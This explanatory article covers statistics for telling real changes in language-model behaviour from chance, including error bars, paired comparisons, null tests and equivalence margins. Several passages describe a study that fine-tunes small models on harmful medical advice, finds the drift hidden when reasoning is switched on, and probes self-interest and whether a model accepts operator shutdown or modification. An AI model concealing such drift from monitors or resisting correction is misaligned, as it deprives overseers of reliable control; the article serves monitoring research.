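# Telling real changes in AI model behaviour from chance when the evaluation record is short

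## What counts as a change in a model's behaviour

Change detection in AI evaluation means deciding whether a model's behaviour has changed or whether two measurements of the same behaviour differ by chance. The problem arises because large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do not have a fixed answer to a given question. A model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, uses those probabilities to draw one, and repeats until the reply is complete. The same prompt (the text a user sends) can therefore get different replies even when the model has not changed.

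Evaluators score a model's replies to find out how often it solves a problem, refuses a request or misleads a user. Many have only two test sessions some months apart, a handful of serious incidents, or the scores of six or seven model releases. People still conclude from such short records that a provider has quietly made its model worse, or that AI progress has sped up. They are sometimes right, but telling when requires some established statistics and a clear idea of what "the model's behaviour" refers to.

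### Behaviour as a distribution

Richter, He and colleagues (2025) made the idea precise in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. In their definition, a prompt X is drawn at random from a population of prompts, such as all the medical questions that users might send, and the model M produces a reply, M(X). A scoring function B assigns the prompt and reply a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The behaviour distribution is how often each score would occur in the long run if this process were repeated indefinitely.

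It is more useful to define a model's behaviour without the scoring function, which some definitions include, because a scoring rule can change while the replies stay the same. A model's behaviour distribution is the probability of each kind of output when the model runs in a stated configuration on a stated population of prompts. The configuration is everything that affects outputs besides the weights, which are the numbers set by training. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning before an answer, the available tools and the software that serves the model.

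We can't observe this distribution directly. Each reply is a single draw from it, which is weak evidence about the whole. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper treats this as a possible sign of unannounced changes in the provider's infrastructure. That may be right, but a model that writes a passing function 80% of the time will pass on the first day and fail on the second in 16% of pairs of days, even if nothing has changed.

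A benchmark score averages many answers, so it is steadier than a single answer, but it is still a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger unseen population, so the score estimates the model's average over that population. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two different models. In a public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

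### What can move a score

This month's score can differ from last month's because of chance, the model's weights, its configuration, or the measurement, which includes the choice of prompts. Chance can change the score even when nothing else has changed. The weights change when a provider trains the model further, and Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers do this without changing the model's name.

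A model's configuration can matter as much as its weights, as one of Kaplan's experiments shows. He used medical advice to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. With reasoning switched on, the answers looked no different from those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. A difference appeared only at 90%. When Kaplan switched reasoning off and tested the same weights again, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

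The model's weights had changed, and so had its behaviour distribution with reasoning off, but the test found no change in the distribution with reasoning on. Whether the model changed can therefore be answered only for a stated configuration. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead defines "no change" as identical model parameters. That definition suits a customer who wants to know whether the provider has swapped the product. It fits less well with the paper's own list of possible modifications, which includes edits to the system prompt, because these leave the parameters unchanged.

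Results can also change because the measurement changed, as when an evaluator replaces the AI model that grades the replies or rewords the prompts. A fixed measurement can also mislead if it responds to something other than the quality of interest. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that fewer of the June version's programs would run directly, and that this version added text around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected to the check because it tested only whether the whole reply would run as a program, so the extra text counted as failure even if the code was correct.

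### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In a more famous test from the same comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The June version was much less accurate, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had lost mathematical ability.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that, in most cases, neither version checked for divisors. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A model that always says "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes and 0% on a list of composites. On an even mixture it scores about 50%, and so does a model that always says "composite". The behaviour distribution had therefore changed a lot because the default guess had changed, but both versions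 lacked the ability to test for primes.

A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, and a tendency, or propensity, is something it is inclined to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it). A model may perform poorly because its competence is low, because the prompt fails to bring the skill out, or because a habit interferes with it. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers examine both capabilities and tendencies such as hallucination.

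Tendencies are harder to score because more is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a model with a liking for red that must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to spoil the choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. They therefore model the chance of success as a hill, proportional to

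σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the limits between which the task tolerates it, a sets how steep the sides are, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Move the upper limit b₂ off to infinity and only the rising half remains, which is the usual model of a capability.

A success rate over many pots depends on both the model's preference and how many of the pots are close calls, so a change in the rate does not necessarily mean the preference has changed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add that simple rates mix tendency with capability whenever the test situations vary in difficulty. For example, a falling rate of harmful answers may mean that the model has become less willing to give them or that the newer requests are too hard for it.

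### Five refusals, then nine

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 harmless medical questions at random from a large pool, sends them to a deployed model and counts 5 refusals. A month later she draws another 100 from the same pool and counts 9. The observed refusal rate has nearly doubled. Has the model become more cautious?

A hypothesis test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the model's true refusal rate were the same in both months. The result depends on the standard error, which is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For a rate p from n independent answers, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.2 percentage points for last month's 5% and 2.9 points for this month's 9%. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(2.2² + 2.9²), or about 3.6 points.

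The observed difference of 4 points is only 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. If the model refuses 7% of such questions in both months, two samples of 100 questions will differ by at least four refusals about a third of the time.

A confidence interval presents the same information more usefully. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. Here the interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 11. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with no change, but they are also compatible with a tripling of the refusal rate.

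Any test for a change can report one that didn't happen or miss one that did. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a change when there is none. By convention, evaluators often accept a rate of 5%, which means reporting a change only when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. After 5 refusals last month, this month's count would have had to reach 13 to pass that threshold. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a stated size. If the true refusal rate rose from 5% to 9%, the power would be only about 20%.

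Failing to find a change therefore does not show that there was none. With 100 questions a month, the likely result is "no significant difference" whether the refusal rate stayed the same or nearly doubled. Changes in rarer behaviour are even harder to detect. Kaplan asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is real. Even with 1,000 independent answers in each sample, the standard error of that difference is about 0.36 percentage points, so chance could again easily produce the half-point rise.

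A test can detect more real changes if the evaluator tolerates more false alarms. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces a test for free text, where there is no simple count of refusals to compare. The test samples replies under two conditions and compares how similar they are within the original condition with how similar they are across the two. It then shuffles the condition labels to see how large a gap arises by chance. Across eight models, the test caught between 2% and 23% of true differences at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and between 15% and 43% at a rate of 20%. Even at the higher rate, it missed more than half of the true differences for every model.

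A model can count as unchanged even if its behaviour differs slightly. With enough prompts, a test will detect differences too small to matter, so Richter and colleagues let the user set a tolerance. Their test reports a change only when the distance between two behaviour distributions exceeds it. They also checked the false-alarm rate by generating two sets of replies from the same model with different random seeds and running the test as if the sets came from different models. With the tolerance at zero, the test reported a change in fewer than 5% of runs. A false-alarm rate measured on an unchanged model is more reliable than one calculated from a formula, because the formula assumes independent answers.

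### Detecting a change and explaining it

Climate scientists had to separate real changes from natural variation in short records long before AI evaluators did, and two of their terms are useful here. Detection means showing that a change is larger than noise can plausibly explain, without saying why it happened. Attribution means estimating how much each candidate cause contributed to a detected change, with stated confidence. Both definitions closely follow those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021) gives a probability of chance occurrence below 10% as an example of what detection requires. The probability of seeing the four extra refusals by chance is about one in three, far above that threshold.

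Suppose instead that the evaluator had counted 25 refusals. Chance would not be a plausible explanation. But the provider may have retrained the model, edited the system prompt, or cut the reasoning budget, or the evaluator may have switched to a grader that counts hedged answers as refusals. Each of these changes would produce the same count. More prompts of the same kind would shrink the standard error but wouldn't distinguish between the four explanations, so identifying the cause requires evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

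The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) states that unequivocally attributing climate change to a cause would take controlled experiments with the climate, which nobody can run. Someone who holds a model's weights can run controlled experiments on the model, as Kaplan could by changing the reasoning setting and holding the rest fixed. A customer who can reach a model only through the provider's interface is closer to the climatologist's position and has to argue from patterns and by ruling out alternatives.

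The IPCC report also warns that a real change can go undetected because the chosen measure is insensitive to it. Kaplan found that a single overall score would have missed the drift he had induced, because it was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour. The report further warns that people tend to ask about causes only after they notice something striking. An anomaly picked out because it was large will look significant in the data that suggested it, so a fair test of users' suspicions about a model needs fresh data.

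### Three kinds of short record

"Short" can describe quite different shortages, and extra effort relieves some of them better than others.

An evaluator who repeatedly tests one deployed model can easily run more prompts in each session, but has few sessions to compare. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Thousands more conversations in each session would have made both estimates more precise, but would still have left only two sessions, which cannot show how much results vary from month to month when the provider changes nothing. Once the provider has withdrawn the old version, no one can go back to collect a larger baseline.

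A short record may contain few or no rare events, such as serious incidents in use. A behaviour that appears in 0.4% of answers will be absent from about two thirds of samples of 100 answers. Laboratory testers can run more prompts, at extra cost. Outside the laboratory, nobody can produce more incidents on demand, and often nobody knows how many times the model was used while the known incidents occurred.

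With successive models, by contrast, each score can be quite precise, but there are few models to compare. By Miller's formula, the score of a model that gets about 65% on a test of 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. But a developer releases only a few models a year, so a claim that progress has sped up may rest on three models before the supposed turn and three after it. Using a longer test doesn't increase that number. Each new model also differs from the last in size, training data and default settings at once, so the cause of even a clear jump in scores remains uncertain.

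## How much results vary when nothing has changed

Results differ between repeated tests of an unchanged model because of the choice of questions, the randomness in the model's answers, the grader and the hardware that runs the model. When a developer trains a new version, the random numbers used in training also cause variation.

### Questions and answers

Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each of them K times. On each question the model has a long-run success rate, x, which is the share of its answers that would be right if it kept answering forever. Questions differ in difficulty, so another draw of n questions would give another average. On any given question, the model also succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Miller adds these two effects to get the variance of the mean score, which is the square of its standard error:

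(V + W/K) / n

Here V is the variance of x from question to question, and W is the variance of a single answer to a fixed question, averaged over questions. For answers that are either right or wrong, the variance for each question is x(1 − x). Adding questions reduces the whole expression, but adding answers per question reduces only W/K, so V/n remains.

In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with one answer per question and 2.9 with two. Collecting the same 400 answers from 400 different questions lowers it to 2.5.

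Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. In a true/false test, a question it used to get right 60% of the time is then always answered correctly, and one it got right 40% of the time is always answered wrongly. In the example above, W drops from 1/6 to 0, but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total is the same as before, and extra answers no longer reduce it.

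Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off in real results from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from differences between repeated answers at 0.8. Lowering the temperature also changes the configuration, so the test would no longer measure the behaviour that users get.

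### Asking both versions the same questions

An evaluator who compares two versions of a model can give both the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so much of the luck in the draw cancels when she subtracts one score from the other. This is a paired comparison, and its standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the versions' results, question by question.

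If two versions each answer 200 questions and get about 80% right, each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. If they answer different questions, the correlation r between their results is zero and the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points. If they answer the same questions and r is 0.6, it is about 2.5 points. Using the same questions therefore lowers the smallest difference that is significant at the usual 5% level from 7.8 points to 5.0. With different questions, each version would need to answer 500 to give the same precision.

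The gain comes from ignoring questions on which the versions agree. Two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would disagree on about 64 of the 200 questions, with one right and the other wrong. At a correlation of 0.6, they would disagree on only about 26, and the comparison depends on how many of those 26 each version gets right.

Wang measured the noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of a paired difference is close to p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. This is half the unpaired variance, so an evaluator can expect a correlation of about 0.5 on those tests. For the 200 questions, the standard error would be 2.8 points.

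Pairing also makes repeated answers much more useful for detecting a change than for estimating a single score. If the model has not changed, its success rate on each question is the same in both sessions, so V cancels. The variance of the difference is then 2W/(nK), which keeps falling as the number of answers per question, K, grows. If the whole 2.8-point standard error came from randomness in the answers, ten answers per question would reduce it to 0.9.

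Wang found that in paired comparisons between typical models, randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy needs an 11-point lead to pass the 5% significance threshold without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. These data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so they may not apply to refusals or other tendencies.

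Even with unlimited answers to each question, a significant result shows only that the model changed on the questions tested. A change can help on some questions and hurt on others, so the estimate of its average effect across the whole population of questions still depends on which ones the evaluator drew.

### Questions that resemble one another

The formulas so far treat the questions as independent. In many tests they aren't, because several questions are about one passage, or one question is translated into many languages or reworded. A model that fails one version of a question is likely to fail the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new question would.

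Suppose an evaluator writes 30 questions and six paraphrases of each, for 180 prompts in all. If the results within a group correlate at ρ, the 180 prompts carry as much information as

180 / (1 + (6 − 1)ρ)

independent questions. At ρ = 0.5 this effective sample size is about 51. A standard error that treats the prompts as 180 independent questions is too small by a factor of nearly two. Adding paraphrases soon stops helping, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 60 independent questions.

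Miller computed the correction for grouped questions for Anthropic models on three published tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so an evaluator should average them first and then compute the standard error across questions. In a paired comparison, the evaluator applies the group correction to the differences.

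### Graders and hardware

When the answers are free text, evaluators often use another AI model as the judge, which can add variation to the scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models score 141 prompts and responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under several prompt wordings and temperatures. He then estimated how much of the variance in the average score came from each source. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, and disagreements between judges over particular items for another 16.7%. Rerunning the same judge on the same item contributed less than 0.5%. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary.

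An evaluator who only reruns her own pipeline would see almost none of this judge variation. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data can make the problem worse. He built 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt wording, using matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The intervals were reasonably accurate with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the full panel's average verdict only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed them around one judge's opinion.

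These figures include uncertainty about how other judges would have scored the answers. A comparison over time usually needs to account for less uncertainty. If the same judge scores both sessions and is equally lenient in each, the leniency cancels out, as a question's difficulty does. Messing acknowledges that his intervals are too wide when the target is a fixed panel of judges. The comparison can still be misleading if the judge treats the new version differently, for instance because it gives higher scores to that version's style, and Messing's breakdown does not yet include this effect.

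The share of variance from each source also depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%.

Hardware can alter answers even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of addition. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how servers process several users' requests together and split the work across many processors, which can change that order. If "eggs" and "butter" are almost tied as the next word in a recipe, rounding can decide between them, and the rest of the text may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports such differences across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and reports that higher numerical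 precision reduced them. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which such effects made accuracy at temperature 0 vary by up to nine points.

A customer can't see or control these conditions. They may also affect many answers in the same session at once. If so, the formula for independent answers understates the noise.

### The null test

A null test compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any difference observed is noise. An evaluator runs the whole test twice, with the same configuration and fresh random draws, and repeats this enough times to see how large such differences usually are. If 20 null tests gave differences of up to 4 points, a 3-point difference between two months is unremarkable.

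Running an unchanged model twice and comparing the results measures noise directly, without requiring a list of its sources. The comparison includes the judge's inconsistency, hardware effects and any overlap between questions, in whatever proportions they occur, while a formula includes only the variation its author thought of. Richter and colleagues checked their false-alarm rate this way, and Kaplan ran null tests on his drift instrument.

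The null test has to vary the same things as the real comparison. If the evaluator draws fresh questions each month, her null tests need fresh questions too. If the real sessions are weeks apart, null tests from a single afternoon may miss day-to-day variation in serving conditions. Spreading the null tests over several weeks would include that variation, but they are valid only if the provider doesn't change the model during that time, which a customer often can't confirm.

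A handful of null runs gives a poor estimate of the noise if the evaluator looks only at total scores. Wang instead measures how much the answers vary on each question and averages over the questions. In his simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate. But the question-by-question estimate is correct only if the randomness affects each question separately, so it would miss a disturbance that lowers a whole run. Both estimates are worth computing, because if total scores vary much more than expected from the variation in individual answers, that suggests something is affecting many questions at once.

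### Training the same model again

Developers can also train the model again. Training uses random numbers, and a number called the seed determines which ones. With a different seed, the same data and method produce a somewhat different model.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained open models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data and methods, they retrained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and changed only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of added weights they trained. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions at temperature 0. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

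The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare this with a sampling error of ±3.4 points for a test of this size and conclude that training variation was roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, as the notation usually implies, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the ratio is closer to 2.5. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so training variation could be only slightly larger than sampling error or many times larger. Two runs had similar scores and the third scored far lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than even scatter.

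Much of the drop came from logic questions, where the score fell from about 55% to 36%. In that run, 41% of replies also lacked the requested answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. With a new seed, one of their models recognised only 17.3% of true statements, down from 84.7%, because it had started to answer "unknown" instead. As with GPT-4 and the prime numbers, a different default guess looked like a loss of ability. Other behaviour hardly changed. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

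Kirouane and Petrocheilos treat a retrained model as unchanged, so any difference in its score counts as chance. This is right for claims about a training method, such as "this data set makes models better at logic". They calculate that detecting a 6.3-point effect with 90% power would take about 11 seeds for each method, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. But their test is wrong for claims about a deployed model, because the run that scored 68.7% did behave differently from the others, and a customer who received it in place of one of them would have experienced a real change.

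Wang makes a related objection to using variation between seeds as the general standard of noise. A seed can make training fail altogether, and the resulting difference is highly significant by the usual tests. When he compared models that differed only in their seed, one benchmark produced more significant differences than chance predicts and another produced fewer.

### Signal and noise

Whether noise matters depends on the size of the difference an evaluator wants to detect. The signal-to-noise ratio is that difference divided by the typical size of the noise. For a 5-point drop on the 200-question test, the ratio is 1.25 without pairing and 2 with it.

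In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to choosing benchmarks. Developers often train small models on several candidate data sets, then train a large model on the best one. This works only if the data sets rank in the same order for small models as for large ones. The researchers wanted to know which benchmarks make the ranking reliable.

A benchmark's signal can be defined as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of the scores from the last few checkpoints of one training run, also divided by the average. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and neighbouring checkpoints should be almost equally good. If 25 models score between 30% and 42% with an average of 36%, the signal is 0.33. If the last checkpoints' scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 points,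 the noise is 0.025 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 13.

Comparing checkpoints from one training run can substitute for retraining the model, and it takes less compute. To test this, the researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across the final checkpoints also varied more between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for.) The full study covers 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, and either 375 open models, according to the abstract, or 465, according to the introduction.

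The main test used models trained on 25 different data sets and measured how often a pair of small models ranked in the same order as the corresponding pair of billion-parameter models. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this agreement with an R² of 0.63 across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. Noise also helped predict the error in forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores, though less closely, with an R² of 0.43.

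The researchers then tried three ways of raising the ratio:

- **Dropping noisy parts of a test.** The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios gave a better ratio than the full exam, and the small models' rankings were right 2.6 points more often. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.
- **Averaging the last few checkpoints.** On the average of all 30 benchmarks, the share of correct rankings rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.
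- **Scoring probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.** This score measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the ratio went from 2.0 to 41.8 and correct rankings from 68.3% to 95.3%.

Using probabilities helped most on problems that small models almost never solve. These models all score near zero when their answers are marked right or wrong, but the probability they give the right answer still separates better models from worse ones. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't directly measure the replies that users see.

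The framework's definition of noise is narrower than Miller's. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the noise figure leaves out variation from the choice of questions, which is Wang's main complaint about methods of this kind. Heineman and colleagues reply that some benchmarks look precise by the usual formulas, but their scores still jump from one checkpoint to the next. Both points hold, because the methods measure different kinds of variation. The signal also depends on which models are compared. A benchmark that easily separates 25 different models may still be too noisy to reveal a small change in one of them.

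*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how widely the number of repetitions needed can vary. Żatuchin studied how many brands a model names when users ask for recommendations, and calculated what share of the variation in average results reflected real differences between questions. The share was 96% with five runs of 250 distinct questions. It was 27%, with an interval from 0 to 52%, with five runs of five versions of one question, because the versions differed so little. The first edition recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that the calculation had used synthetic data. He now recommends a pilot study. His company sells a product that uses the method.

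### When the sample is too small for the usual formula

The 95% intervals above assume that an average over many questions follows a normal distribution. This assumption can be badly wrong when there are few questions. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 95% is asked 20 questions. More than a third of the time, it gets all 20 right, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. Overall, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate only about 64% of the time.

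Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, where they find that it usually makes error bars far too small. Wang considers it adequate above about 100 questions. The approximation also needs a reasonable number of both outcomes. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contain the true refusal rate about 88% of the time when that rate is 5%, and close to 95% of the time when it is 50%.

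A paired comparison depends on the number of questions on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on ten and the new version wins eight, the probability of a split at least that uneven when nothing has changed is 11% by exact calculation, but the normal approximation gives about 6%.

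## The smallest change a test can find, and what a null result means

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how large a change it is likely to detect. If the test then finds nothing, she can calculate how large a change it may have missed. Both calculations start from the standard error.

### The minimum detectable change

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test finds with a stated power, usually 80%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that large, half of the estimates from repeated tests would fall below the threshold and half above it, so the power would be only 50%.

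For 80% of the estimates to pass the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of values in a normal distribution lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The minimum detectable change is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

Suppose an evaluator asks one version of a model 500 questions and the next version 500 different questions, and about 90% of the answers are acceptable. Each version's rate of acceptable answers has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 1.90 points. The minimum detectable change is 2.8 × 1.90, or about 5.3 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving the minimum detectable change takes 2,000 questions for each version.

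The calculation assumes that the noise stays the same when the rate changes, which is only roughly true. Rates nearer 50% are noisier, so the rate must fall by about 6 points for this test to reach 80% power, but rise by only 4.7. The error is larger for rare behaviour and small samples. For 100 medical questions a month and a refusal rate of 5%, the calculation gives a smallest detectable change of 8.6 points, but the true rate would have to rise by about 12 points, to 17%, for the test to detect the change 80% of the time.

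The two samples can also differ in size. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the general formula as

2.8 × s × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the sample sizes and s is the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.3 for a 90% rate. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, its sample stays at 500. Putting 2,000 questions to the new version lowers the minimum detectable change from 5.3 points to 4.2, but even an unlimited number couldn't take it below 3.8.

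When both versions answer the same n questions K times each, and their answers are equally random, Miller's formula for the minimum detectable change becomes

2.8 × √((D + 2W/K)/n).

W is again the average variance of a single answer to a fixed question. D is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two versions' long-run success rates, so it measures how unevenly the change affects different questions. Miller's example has 198 questions, D = 1/9 and W = 1/6. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable change from about 13 points to 7.5, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6. Even with no randomness in the answers, detecting a 3-point change would take 969 questions. Miller invented the inputs but considers them realistic, and recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test.

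The minimum detectable change refers to true changes, but people often mistakenly apply it to estimates. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 70% of the minimum detectable change. In the example with 500 questions per version, an estimated fall of 4.5 points would be significant. The test can also detect true changes below the minimum, but less often. It would detect a true change of 3 points about a third of the time.

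A test with 80% power still misses one in five changes of the stated size. The minimum detectable change is 16% larger at 90% power and 29% larger at 95%. Kaplan suggests a higher power for safety monitoring, where missing a change may do more harm than a false alarm. He also says that detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Those replies have to come from many questions, and Kaplan points out that a test of misalignment by Betley and colleagues has only eight.

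### What "no change found" rules out

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing to tell whether a non-significant result reflects a negligible change or noisy data. The evaluator first decides which changes are too small to matter, such as those of up to 5 points in either direction. She then tests whether the data rule out a fall of more than 5 points and, separately, a rise of more than 5 points. If they rule out both, the two versions are equivalent within that margin.

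She can do both tests at once by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. This interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end. The true change can't be both a large rise and a large fall, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

Suppose the first version gives 450 acceptable answers out of 500 and the second gives 445. The estimated fall is 1 point, with a 90% interval from a fall of 4.2 to a rise of 2.2. The versions are equivalent within 5 points, but the data can't establish equivalence within 3.

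The equivalence bound is the smallest range around zero that contains this interval, here ±4.2 points. The evaluator can then report "no change larger than 4.2 points" instead of "no change found". For the 5 and 9 refusals in 100 medical questions, the bound is about 10 points.

The bound depends on the result, unlike the minimum detectable change, which depends only on the design. Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a change of the same size. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when nothing has changed, the evaluator needs a margin of at least 2.93 standard errors, or 5.6 points with 500 questions per version.

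*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest bound its data support, so the result doesn't depend on a margin the researchers picked. This is a good way to report a null result, but someone still has to decide whether the bound is small enough. Researchers who choose a margin after seeing the data may be tempted to pick one that the result meets, so Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting it in advance.

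*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) set its margin at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before the run. One comparison used a faster way of generating text that provably leaves the behaviour distribution unchanged, apart from rounding. On a Llama model, the faster method scored 0.14 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. A significance test alone would have indicated a loss of quality, but the whole interval was inside the margin.

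Few people who claim equivalence set a margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (a version stored with less numerical precision to save memory) performs as well as the original. None had a numerical margin set in advance, and none came with the question-by-question results a reader would need to test whether the difference fell within a margin. The sample is small, and Singh does not say that any of the claims is false.

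### Kaplan's test with known doses

A drift test is easier to trust if it has detected changes whose strength the tester controlled. In his October 2026 drift study, Kaplan created such changes in two small open models, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase.

He tested two traits with 30 questions each, and each question was phrased six ways, for 180 prompts per trait. The self-interest questions test whether the model turns down resources or influence its task doesn't require. The oversight questions test whether it agrees that its operator may stop or modify it. Another 35 requests, from the public benchmark HarmBench, test whether it refuses to help with something harmful. A larger Llama model graded each reply as aligned or not.

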